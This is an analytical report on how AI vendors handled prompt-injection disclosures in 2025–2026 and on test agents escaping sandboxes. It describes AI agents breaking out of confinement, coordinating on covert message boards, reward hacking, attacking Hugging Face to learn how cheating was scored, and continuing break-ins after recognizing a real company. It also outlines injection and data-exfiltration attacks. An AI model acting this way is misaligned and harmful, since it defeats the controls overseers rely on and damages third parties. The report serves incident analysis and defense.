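Most public warnings about prompt injection were addressed to the whole industry, so no single company had to answer them. When a researcher reports the flaw in a specific product to its maker, anyone can measure how long the maker takes to act. Between December 2025 and August 2026, one company released its first patch four days after receiving such a report. Another ignored its report for 39 days, and two more had products that still leaked or corrupted data when the researchers published their findings.

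Security researchers usually follow a procedure called coordinated disclosure. The researcher reports the flaw privately, gives the vendor time to fix it, usually 90 days, and then publishes. The deadline is meant to change the vendor's incentives by adding the risk of public embarrassment on a known date to the vague risk of a future loss. While a flaw stays secret, the vendor has little reason to fix it, because customers would bear most of the harm from an attack and cannot complain about a flaw they don't know exists. When the researcher publishes, customers, journalists and attackers can all learn of the flaw on the same day. The vendor gets thanked if it has a patch ready and otherwise has to explain why it doesn't.

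### Cline's 39 days

Cline's open-source coding agent had passed five million installations by early 2026. In December 2025 the company set up another AI agent to read every bug report filed on its public GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could plant instructions in a bug report and, through that agent, reach the credentials Cline uses to publish its software.

Security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the problem within days, and his *Clinejection* (2026) describes his attempts to report it. On January 1 he filed a private report through GitHub and emailed Cline's advertised security address. He wrote to one of Cline's developers on January 8 and sent the chief executive a direct message on January 18, but nobody answered any of these messages. A last email on February 7 got him only a ticket number, so he published his findings on February 9.

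Cline removed the vulnerable agent within 30 minutes, according to its *Postmortem* (2026). Two days later the company told Khan that "our response time to your initial report was unacceptable" and promised to handle reports faster. It also told him it had revoked every credential an attacker might have stolen.

Cline had missed one credential. Programmers get its command-line tool through npm, a public registry of software packages, and whoever was replacing the npm credential had deleted the wrong one. Cline then checked the result on a page that did not list the credential still in use. Khan had already forwarded an anonymous message whose sender claimed to hold working Cline credentials. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used the remaining credential to publish a tampered version of the tool that also installed the personal assistant OpenClaw. Cline replaced the tampered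 version about eight hours later. The company acknowledged to Khan that his doubts had been right.

*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), written for the security firm StepSecurity, reported that programmers downloaded the tampered version about 4,000 times. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* gives the package's normal downloads as around 90,000 a week, or roughly 4,300 in eight hours, so people kept installing it at about the usual rate.

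The security advisory, listed in the OSV database as *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), has a severity rating of "low," and Cline stressed that OpenClaw is legitimate software. Likhith considered OpenClaw dangerous to install on somebody's machine without asking, because it keeps running in the background with access to files and the command line. Michael Bargury, who investigated the attack in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), wrote of the rating that "this is as high as it gets." The rating is defensible as a description of the harm done, but the same credential would have let the intruder send anything to those 4,000 machines.

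The intruder attacked Cline on the night of January 27, almost two weeks before Khan published his post, according to a deleted bug report that Bargury recovered. The post therefore did not prompt the attack, although the tampered release came eight days after it. Khan had tested the flaw on his own publicly visible copy of Cline's code, and the intruder apparently found the method there. Khan therefore bears some responsibility for the leak, although he never attacked Cline's real system. Keeping the flaw private had protected nobody, and Cline could have prevented the theft by acting at any time in the first 26 days after Khan reported it.

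### Superhuman and Notion

The email app Superhuman received a comparable report on Friday night, December 5, 2025. PromptArmor, a company that monitors AI vendors for security problems, had found that when a user asked the app's assistant to summarize recent mail, a planted email could make the assistant send the contents of dozens of other messages to an attacker. According to PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, Superhuman acknowledged the report that night, switched off the affected features on Monday and released its first patch on Tuesday. It released more patches on December 18, and again in January after PromptArmor found further vulnerabilities. PromptArmor published its findings with Superhuman's cooperation on January 12, 38 days after its first report, whereas Khan had waited 39 days for Cline to take any action.

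PromptArmor ranked Superhuman's response in "the top percentile" of those it had seen to AI flaws, but Superhuman had failed to prevent a known type of leak. The emails leaked through images that the app loaded automatically. Microsoft had fixed this type of leak in its Bing chatbot in 2023 after a report from Johann Rehberger, and many other vendors then did the same, as he recounts in *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*. Superhuman's mail app restricted which sites images could come from, but Willison, in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, traced the leak to an exception for a Google address that attackers could also use to collect data.

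On December 24, PromptArmor reported a similar leak in the assistant in Notion, a note-taking and document app. Five days later, PromptArmor heard that Notion was closing the report as "Not Applicable." PromptArmor published its findings on January 7. Notion got in touch the same day and deployed a fix that night. According to PromptArmor's *Notion AI*, staff at HackerOne, a company that receives and sorts bug reports for other firms, had apparently rejected the report before anyone at Notion saw it.

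### Copilot for Word and Grok

Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, found that Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, would follow instructions hidden in a Word document when a user drew on that document to write another. In his demonstration, Copilot halved the financial figures in a report and copied the hidden text into the new file, which could then infect the next one. Microsoft replied to Måløy and tried repeatedly to fix the flaw, but did not succeed.

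iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* gives the sequence. Måløy reported the flaw on March 6, 2026. In early April Microsoft released a new version of Copilot's editing feature that resisted his original wording. He reworded the text and it worked again, and Microsoft opened a second case the day after he reported this. On July 14 it moved Copilot for Word to a newer OpenAI model. Måløy had beaten that too by July 15.

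*Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026) was published on July 28, after 144 days and two extensions of the usual 90-day disclosure deadline. In a passage quoted in jmason.ie's *AI Worming through Word* (2026), the researcher credits Microsoft with "closing the specific payloads reported" but writes that changing the wording does not change the underlying flaw. He also thanked the company for its collaboration.

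Adversa AI, which sells security software for AI agents, found that when a user asked xAI's chatbot Grok to summarize a malicious web page, the page's owner could obtain the user's name, approximate location and all their prompts from that conversation. The user saw no warning and did not have to click anything. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) says the company reported the flaw to xAI on June 3. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no timetable for a fix, and it did not answer further messages on August 4 and 10. The attack still worked on August 19, and Adversa published its findings the next day. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) noted that the attack still worked when the article was published.

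SpaceX, which had bought xAI earlier in the year, did not respond when The Register requested comment for *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*. In 2024, xAI spent weeks questioning another researcher about a set of Grok flaws, then closed every report as "Informational," according to Willison's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*.

### What separated the fast from the slow

| Product | Reported | Published | Days between | State of the flaw at publication |
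|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman | Dec 5, 2025 | Jan 12, 2026 | 38 | Fixed, with the first patch on day 4 |
| Notion AI | Dec 24, 2025 | Jan 7, 2026 | 14 | Open, then fixed that night |
| Cline | Jan 1, 2026 | Feb 9, 2026 | 39 | Open, then removed within 30 minutes |
| Copilot for Word | Mar 6, 2026 | Jul 28, 2026 | 144 | Known wordings blocked, new ones effective |
| Grok | Jun 3, 2026 | Aug 20, 2026 | 78 | Open |

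Five cases cannot show how often vendors neglect reports, especially since flaws that companies fix quietly may never be written up. The cases are more useful for ruling out explanations.

The nature of the Word flaw explains Microsoft's difficulty well. Måløy reported two other Copilot problems in 2026, and Microsoft addressed both. A malicious web page could plant a false memory in the assistant, which Microsoft fixed automatically for every customer. Hidden instructions in outside emails could distort Copilot's summaries and replies in Outlook, and that fix works only if the customer has turned on a particular setting. Since Microsoft acted on these two reports from the same researcher in the same year, general indifference to reports is unlikely to explain why it left the Word flaw open. Måløy argues that a filter good enough to catch the Word attack would need to be about as capable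 as the model it protects, which would make it vulnerable to the same tricks.

Whether a flaw counts as narrow also depends on what functionality the vendor is willing to give up. Cline needed only half an hour because it deleted the agent that read bug reports, which was a convenience for its own staff. Superhuman turned off features while it worked on them. Microsoft could presumably stop the Word attack by preventing Copilot from drawing on other people's documents, but customers pay for Copilot partly because it can use those documents.

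xAI can't plead the same difficulty, because it could restrict where Grok sends data. Adversa AI recommends controls of this kind, and although it sells a product that provides them, the advice doesn't depend on buying it. Rony Utevsky, its lead researcher, told The Register that the data theft fails against Google's Gemini, because code that Gemini runs cannot contact outside websites. Adversa could still use its method to make Gemini write material that Google's filters normally block. It never told Google, whose disclosure program excludes attacks of that sort, and yet the method's success rate against Gemini fell sharply between June and August. Adversa doesn't know why.

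Notion is the clearest case of lost information. The people who first read the report did not work for Notion and misjudged it. Nobody concealed it, which fits Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy. Notion's staff fixed the flaw within hours of learning about it, but publication also embarrassed the company, so the quick fix doesn't prove that information was the only obstacle. Superhuman acted within three days while its flaw was still secret, which suggests that a company can respond quickly without public embarrassment.

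Cline is harder to excuse on these grounds. Khan tried GitHub, two email addresses and the chief executive, so one neglected inbox doesn't explain the company's failure to respond. Reading a report is not always enough when the type of flaw is unfamiliar. In 2024, the workplace chat company Slack took five days to tell PromptArmor that there was insufficient evidence of a vulnerability, according to SC Media. Slack later patched it.

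A shortage of engineers explains little about these delays. Cline had raised $32 million, and the first step of its repair was quick, but it lacked someone to read incoming security reports. That job is growing because AI tools now find flaws much faster than people repair them. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites the OpenInfra Foundation, which supports open-source infrastructure software and issued 20 security advisories in one quarter of 2026, compared with two in all of 2025. A vendor that could once get by with checking its security inbox occasionally may soon need several people to sort the reports.

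In all five cases, the loss would have fallen first on users, through stolen messages, false figures or a compromised computer. This may explain why vendors could respond slowly, but it does little to explain why their responses differed. Superhuman's users were just as exposed as Grok's, and the two companies behaved very differently.

### Deadlines without a fix

Cline and Notion acted within a day of the publicity because both could remove the flaw that quickly. The threat of publicity is weaker when a vendor has no complete fix, since further work may not spare it the embarrassment. Disclosure policies commonly assume that a fix will arrive. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy for flaws it finds in other people's software, the company generally waits 30 days after a patch is available before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install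 it. The 30-day period does not start if there is no patch.

Måløy gave Microsoft 54 days beyond the usual deadline, and in that time Microsoft produced one fix, which lasted about a day. A deadline can even encourage such short-lived fixes, because blocking the exact wording in a report is quick and gives the vendor something to show. Publication probably also hurts a vendor less when everyone expects the flaw. Willison remarked that Microsoft had "unsurprisingly" found no mitigation for the full class of attack. Customers did not seem to be leaving, either. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* reported that Copilot had 30 million paid seats.

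Leaving a report open also makes it harder for the researcher to decide whether to publish. A researcher who publishes a flaw can normally tell users to install a patch, but Måløy could only warn them of the danger, and doing so would also alert attackers. He judged that silence would leave organizations just as exposed and unable to take precautions. He withheld his exact wording and advised customers to treat every outside document as untrusted, check their sources before drafting with Copilot, and review whatever it had touched.

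Researchers could still set deadlines for steps a vendor can finish, such as limiting where an agent can send data or issuing a public advisory to customers. Even an advisory would be a change for some of the largest companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reported that the three firms had paid researchers for finding flaws in their agents but issued no public advisories. Security teams use advisories to learn which programs to update, so without them, people running older versions may never learn that they are exposed.

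## OpenAI's alerts before its test agents broke into Hugging Face

The researchers who reported flaws to Cline, Microsoft and xAI had no control over the products. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI received warnings from its own employees and monitoring tools about AI agents that it was running itself and meant to confine to a sandbox. In late May, on June 27 and on July 5, employees saw signs that agents were breaking the rules, but the work either continued or soon resumed. From July 11 to 13, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

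Most of what outsiders know about those decisions comes from OpenAI's technical report of August 26, 2026. In it, OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." OpenAI's blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should" instead of "could." The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than either statement. Whether an earlier response would have prevented the breach depends on which signal OpenAI had acted on, and how.

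### The test

OpenAI measures how well its models can hack so that it knows what safeguards they need before release. In one of its tests, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a known vulnerability. OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards against hacking, because it can learn little about what a model could do if the model refuses to hack. It therefore relied mainly on the sandbox to keep the agents away from other people's computers.

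Many of the tasks may have no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers from the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research, cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once and let some of them work for days. Most of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest, about 5%, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

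OpenAI had anticipated that agents might get out of the sandbox. The company writes that it designed the sandbox's controls against risks including "unauthorized or uncontrolled outbound network activity." It had balanced those controls against usefulness, since some tasks required agents to browse the web or install software.

### From late May to July 20

On May 12, during training, an agent asked other agents for a file it needed by leaving a note in an internal service that supplied software packages to the sandboxes. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. On May 26, agents also reached the internet from environments where OpenAI had not allowed access. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed "instances of disallowed internet access." OpenAI does not say which team this was, whom it told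 or what it did next.

A month later, on June 26, agents gained administrator control of the package service. The next day a security monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the service to exchange messages and to move through the network. The on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required."

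The agents' activity grew so heavy that the service stopped working late on July 4. This time the responders found that agents had taken it over. They shut it down, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions and reported the flaw to its developer. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7.

The restrictions held for a few hours. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined started at about 21:00 UTC on July 7, and OpenAI's records show agents back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on July 8. They got out through previously unknown flaws in the supporting software. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used a new message board, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack's main aim was to learn how ExploitGym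 was scored so that the agents could disguise their cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not check for that kind of cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13 and announced the breach on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data had been affected. By then agents were also breaking into OpenAI's research systems, where they read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. A July 19 alert about that activity finally led to an investigation. On July 20 OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had collected, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the breach. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role a day later.

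### What each group could have stopped

OpenAI has not published what any of the earlier halts would have cost, so the last column below is inferred from the kind of work involved.

| Date | Who knew what | What they could have stopped or asked others to stop | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team had seen an agent use the message board, and some forbidden internet access | The training runs involved | Delay to research models that OpenAI did not plan to release |
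| June 27 | On-call responders had traced network scanning and the message board to one evaluation | That evaluation | The remaining results of one run |
| July 5–7 | Responders knew that agents had taken over the package service | The restart of hacking evaluations | Later test results, and perhaps later product releases |
| July 17 | Staff knew that someone had breached Hugging Face | The evaluations still running, if anyone had suspected them | A few days of testing |

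Stopping the evaluation on June 27 would probably not have been enough to protect Hugging Face. The agents that attacked it belonged to new runs, which OpenAI launched at least ten days after that day's alert, and they escaped through different flaws from the one OpenAI had repaired. A halt would have helped mainly by giving someone a reason to ask why agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were working together.

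Intervening in late May might have changed more. OpenAI says it trained the research model during the weeks when the model could reach the message board and the internet, and it thinks this experience made the idea of using the service as a message board more obvious to the agents in July. If OpenAI had blocked access to both in May, the model might not have learned to look for them. But interrupting a training run is expensive, and OpenAI had the least evidence in May.

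The July 7 restart was most directly connected to the breach, which began four days later. A longer delay would at least have postponed the breach and might have prevented it, depending on how OpenAI's staff used the extra time. Looking for more flaws in the package service might have worked, although its own developer did not know about these flaws. Reading the agents' messages would have been easier and revealed more.

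The pause that OpenAI announced in August allows a rough estimate of how many false alarms would have been worth tolerating. For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training, on models it intended to release. If halting an evaluation for a day were as disruptive as a day of that pause, OpenAI could have halted evaluations for a day in response to each of 14 alerts, 13 of them harmless, without more disruption than the pause caused. That assumption surely overstates the disruption, since an evaluation is a much smaller job. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to halting, because OpenAI also paused over the hacking ability of a forthcoming model, but it also leaves out the harm to Hugging Face.

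Judging the on-call staff fairly would also require knowing how many such alerts they received, which OpenAI does not say. If agents set off alarms like this one every day, stopping each time would have made the evaluations impossible to run.

### Who told whom

OpenAI explains the restart by saying that the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time." Word of the board may never have reached those leaders, or they may have heard of it and wrongly judged it unimportant, in which case better reporting would not have helped. OpenAI does not say how much anyone told them.

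The information was readily available. The June 27 responders had identified the board a week before the service failed. When OpenAI took the service offline on July 5, it kept a copy of the storage, which presumably still contained the messages.

No one seems to have hidden anything, which is what Vaughan meant by structural secrecy. OpenAI similarly writes that agents' behavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognizing it can take people from several specialist teams. A security engineer may see agents' notes in a package service as misuse of the service, while someone who trains models is more likely to see that supposedly isolated agents have started to cooperate.

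In *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the failure to act on these sightings, or to pass them on, "by far the biggest and most alarming" of OpenAI's mistakes. He recalls that Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, had said the company did not know its agents were communicating. The technical report shows that some employees did know. Both statements can be true if Stuckey was speaking for the leadership, but then the news may have taken weeks to reach him.

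In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues report that several OpenAI researchers told them these models had tended to create unauthorized message boards since at least May. This suggests that more than one team knew, but the footnote gives no date for when the researchers learned this, and they may have found out only during the investigation.

Lost information therefore explains the July restart well but the June 27 decision poorly. The responders that day had traced the activity to its source and still thought the evaluation could continue. Like the Marshall managers who heard the case against launching Challenger, they did not need a better system for reporting problems. OpenAI's word "advised" also implies that someone else had the final say, but the company has not said who that was or what they understood.

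### A fault that looked contained

The staff may have let the evaluation continue because they mistook a near miss for a fault that was already under control. ExploitGym instructs agents to hack, so network scanning looks much like the assigned task. The alert came from activity inside OpenAI's research environment, and there is no sign that the responders knew of any damage elsewhere.

OpenAI's response on July 5 fits the same explanation. The responders treated the takeover as a software flaw and repaired it competently. They did not deal with the agents, which were persistent, had tasks that many of them could not solve, and ran on a model that had already learned to get help from other agents. Blocking one route was not enough because the agents kept trying others.

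Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI expected its models to keep trying to reach the internet and that "everyone was basically fine with it," which would be normalization of deviance. The events fit this only partly, because OpenAI's response grew stronger, from an observation in May to an investigation in June and a shutdown in July.

July was different because the agents had caused an outage in a tool that OpenAI's own research depended on, so staff had to repair it to get the work moving again. Acting on June 27 would have required the same staff to interrupt work that was still going smoothly. A company under pressure to keep its runs going would make both choices, but so would one that believed the problem was contained. The public record isn't enough to distinguish these explanations because, as Mowshowitz complains, OpenAI has released nothing about what its employees were thinking.

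The usual argument about externalities also fits this case imperfectly. Hugging Face suffered a breach it had no part in causing, but OpenAI had a lot to lose too. Its agents gained administrator access to part of its own cloud systems, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed it, and 15 states told it to preserve its documents. A well-informed executive thinking only of OpenAI's interests might well have stopped the evaluation in June.

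The law did less to encourage caution. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to secure them and report serious incidents. But The Next Web points out that these duties begin only when a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the damage.

### What training had rewarded

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and is rewarded when it succeeds, which makes it more likely to repeat what it did. OpenAI discovered that some agents had been rewarded for exploiting their surroundings. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the testing setup, copied the original and received full credit. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, which the website did not allow, so the agent took control of the computer it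 was running on and changed the time that way.

OpenAI did not intend any of this. It says that in training runs this large, unreliable infrastructure and small setup errors make it hard to ensure that an agent can solve every task in the intended way. When the proper tools are missing, an agent may succeed by breaking the rules but gets no reward for giving up. During one of the runs that produced the research model, agents probed their environment more and more often. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

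OpenAI found these trends only after the breach, when it reviewed the models' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works), so they do not count as warnings it ignored. OpenAI already had software to monitor such reasoning and applied it to many major training runs and most employees' use of coding agents, but not to the evaluations in which the attack took place.

According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, but the estimate deserves some skepticism because the company, while reviewing its records, tuned its monitors to recognize the kinds of behavior seen in the incident. Monitors tuned that way should be especially good at finding this incident. Someone would also still have had to decide what to do about an earlier alert. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI,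 independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate, which is true of July, although the monitoring worked in June.

OpenAI describes the incident as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events," namely impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. Mowshowitz argues, more convincingly, that these causes were connected and will occur together again. OpenAI had deliberately made the model persistent, and ExploitGym's creators had already warned that some tasks might be impossible. Only the messages could have surprised OpenAI, but its employees had been seeing them since May.

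### What people had predicted

The connection between a note about a missing file and a break-in at another company looks more obvious in hindsight than it was, so what people had said before July matters.

Researchers had known for years that an agent can earn its reward in ways its developers did not intend, which they call "reward hacking." OpenAI published an example a decade ago, in which a program playing a boat-racing game collected the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios after the breach that models had gamed their safety tests before, but that the consequences were becoming more serious.

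Evidence about agents escaping from tests is harder to date. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), security specialists say such escapes are nothing new and are surprised that AI labs had no controls to catch them in real time. But they said this in August, after OpenAI had disclosed the break-in. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports a precedent at Xbow, whose agents look for security holes in its clients' systems. About seven months earlier, Xbow had forgotten to turn on its safeguards during a laboratory test, and its agent broke into a system and stole credentials. Xbow described this to Axios on July 22, the day after OpenAI's disclosure. The case shows that such an escape was possible in 2025, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had been told about it.

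The specific warnings came from inside OpenAI. The public warnings cited here were general, and none was a dated forecast that hundreds of test agents would attack another company together. Mowshowitz does not cite such a forecast in his commentary either.

Those internal signals were detailed enough to act on, because OpenAI had a rule against internet access in certain environments and a team saw agents break it. Recognizing that violation did not require hindsight, though blaming the on-call staff for not foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face in particular would. In May, agents had used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials and set up a repository there, but OpenAI has found no connection between that episode and the July attack, and it does not say whether anyone noticed the episode at the time.

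### What the outside review could check

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine the incident, and their three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including the agents' reasoning, and invited them back twice when the researchers found gaps in the data. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Their report is the best account of what the agents did.

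It covers much less of what people did. OpenAI limited the review to June 26 through July 13, which left out the sightings in May and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. The two sides also agreed to exclude the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. Wijk and colleagues saw only one agent's record from before the package service was rebuilt. They confirm that OpenAI approved the restart on July 7, but they could not examine why, and they did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out.

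Wijk and colleagues describe other limits. There was far too much material for them to read, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, even though agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could remove any information that was not public, but the researchers say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledge that this influenced some of how they drafted and edited the report, but they stand by their findings.

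Some outside critics wanted much more. Forlini noted that OpenAI had left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues partly fill this gap, reporting that the instructions told agents to use only the intended vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the review *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected to the terms of access and asked for the kind of independence that US air-crash investigators have. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's own proposal for a broader type of inquiry, in which outsiders would trace misbehavior back to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR expects that this could take weeks or months.

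OpenAI's admissions are probably reliable, since a company facing a subpoena has little reason to invent missed warnings. It is harder to interpret what OpenAI left out. It has not published the responders' notes and messages from June 27, which would show why the evaluation continued that day. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

### What OpenAI halted and changed

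OpenAI moved quickly once it had made the connection to Hugging Face. On July 20 it blocked ExploitGym from running and cut the sandboxes' network access. By July 23 it had shut down nearly all work with the research model's family, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model itself. This speed is weak evidence that the leaders had lacked information in early July, because by July 20 they knew about a breach at another company, not just a message board.

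Besides pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold in August, and the run was still on hold late that month. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that much of the research on hacking, and on a forthcoming model called Astra, also had to wait for stricter security. OpenAI says the delays were costly.

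The pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically." OpenAI had also concluded that Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its safety framework, and the framework committed the company to pausing at that point. The pause is therefore not clear evidence of how OpenAI responds to a near miss alone.

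OpenAI's new rules address several of the explanations. To reduce the chance of another escape, it is isolating its sandboxes more strictly and adding separate layers of protection, so that one flaw in a supporting service should no longer be enough to let an agent out. During training and evaluation, it now monitors the reasoning of agents that have access to tools and run on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. To keep warnings from getting lost, it is writing down which kinds of behavior staff must escalate, including unauthorized coordination between agents, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. OpenAI is also training models to stop and report a broken task instead of looking for a way around it.

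The most important change for a case like June 27 is that responders now have to justify continuing after a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts. They have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, the evaluation continued because nobody had shown that stopping was necessary. Like the error budgets that Kroll and colleagues recommend, the new rule defines in advance what counts as a reason to stop.

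The rule still depends on people to set the threshold for a severe alert and to take the alert seriously. A tired engineer could dismiss a real one as a false alarm, especially in a test where agents are expected to hack. OpenAI is working on tools that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds. It has not said that it will protect engineers from blame if they stop a valuable run by mistake.

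In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), published six days after the technical report, researchers warn that stronger security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI repaired its package service in early July, but its agents found another way out within hours of the restart.

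## Other test agents that reached real systems

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later and soon found that its Claude models had broken into three other organizations during tests. Over the next two months, similar incidents came to light at Meta, Google and a British government institute, along with more at OpenAI. In most of these cases nobody had noticed any trouble, so there was no report to act on. The labs knew the hazard well enough to want most of the tests kept offline, but no one checked that they were.

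### An open connection at Irregular

Irregular, a security company, tests models for several AI labs before release. In its exercises, an agent is given a fictional scenario and must break into a simulated company to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Neither company knew that the machines could reach the internet.

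Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes how the most damaging case began. Irregular's engineers made up a company name for a scenario about a malicious employee. They normally check that such names don't belong to real businesses, but this time they missed a little-known website. In a handful of runs, models targeted the real site instead of the simulated one. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in four runs and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In all four, it eventually recognized that the company was real, but this never led it to stop.

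Two other Claude models attacked organizations that had no connection to their exercises. One of them, Mythos 5, put harmful software on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before the registry took it down.

Other labs' models had used the same environment. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had also mistaken a real website for its fictional target. Meta's Muse Spark model broke into another company's systems. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini had got into three companies' systems in May.

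The parties don't quite agree about what went wrong. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular," while Anthropic also wrote of a misunderstanding between the two companies. A source told Sabin that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations of how the tests, which typically had internet access, would run. Irregular calls the access unintentional but argues that a realistic test sometimes needs a controlled connection. Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, whereas Anthropic found a different scenario in each of its three incidents. The open connection affected more than one test, although the clash of names was a one-time accident.

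Anthropic knew what it had told the model, and Irregular controlled the machines. Anyone who compared the instructions with the machines would have seen the mistake, but apparently neither company had given anyone that job. Vaughan's term "structural secrecy" usually refers to divisions within one organization, but a contract between two companies can have the same effect. Here, each company could easily assume that the other had checked.

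Reading the test records would have been a poor way to find the fault. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary monitoring software doesn't help much, because it flags most of what an agent legitimately does in a hacking exercise. Anthropic's July search found six bad runs among 141,006. Someone reading runs at random would have had to read about 55,000 of them (39%) to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six.

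Checking whether a machine can reach the internet is far easier, and Anthropic acknowledges that doing so before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The lack of a practical fix therefore does not explain the failure to check. Time pressure may have contributed a little, since Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. Another reason, Anthropic suggests, is that a test containing only fictional companies "may appear to be low-risk."

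Since then, Irregular has promised to document each test's setup with its customers and to check fictional names again before every run. Anthropic now sets requirements for contractors that run its unreleased models without the usual safeguards. It also says it is making repairs as if it alone were responsible, which is sensible because each organization could otherwise leave the work to the other.

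### From one disclosure to the next

Anthropic halted all its hacking evaluations on July 23, the day it began its search, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. On July 27 it told Irregular and contacted the affected organizations. The two it could reach had not noticed the break-ins. Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 about the incident involving OpenAI's models. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), a Reuters story, cites an Irregular spokesperson as saying that all the relevant labs had heard about the incidents by late July. Within eight days, OpenAI's disclosure had led others to an incident that OpenAI didn't know about.

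The break-ins at Irregular had gone unnoticed for months, and the search that uncovered them began only because another company had described a similar problem. This is good evidence that publishing an account of an accident helps others.

Anthropic's first search, however, missed a set of tests that staff found in August while assembling records for an outside review by METR. In those tests, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out a fourth break-in in January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious. METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks and can be extended, whereas researchers from METR and Redwood had six days at OpenAI's offices.

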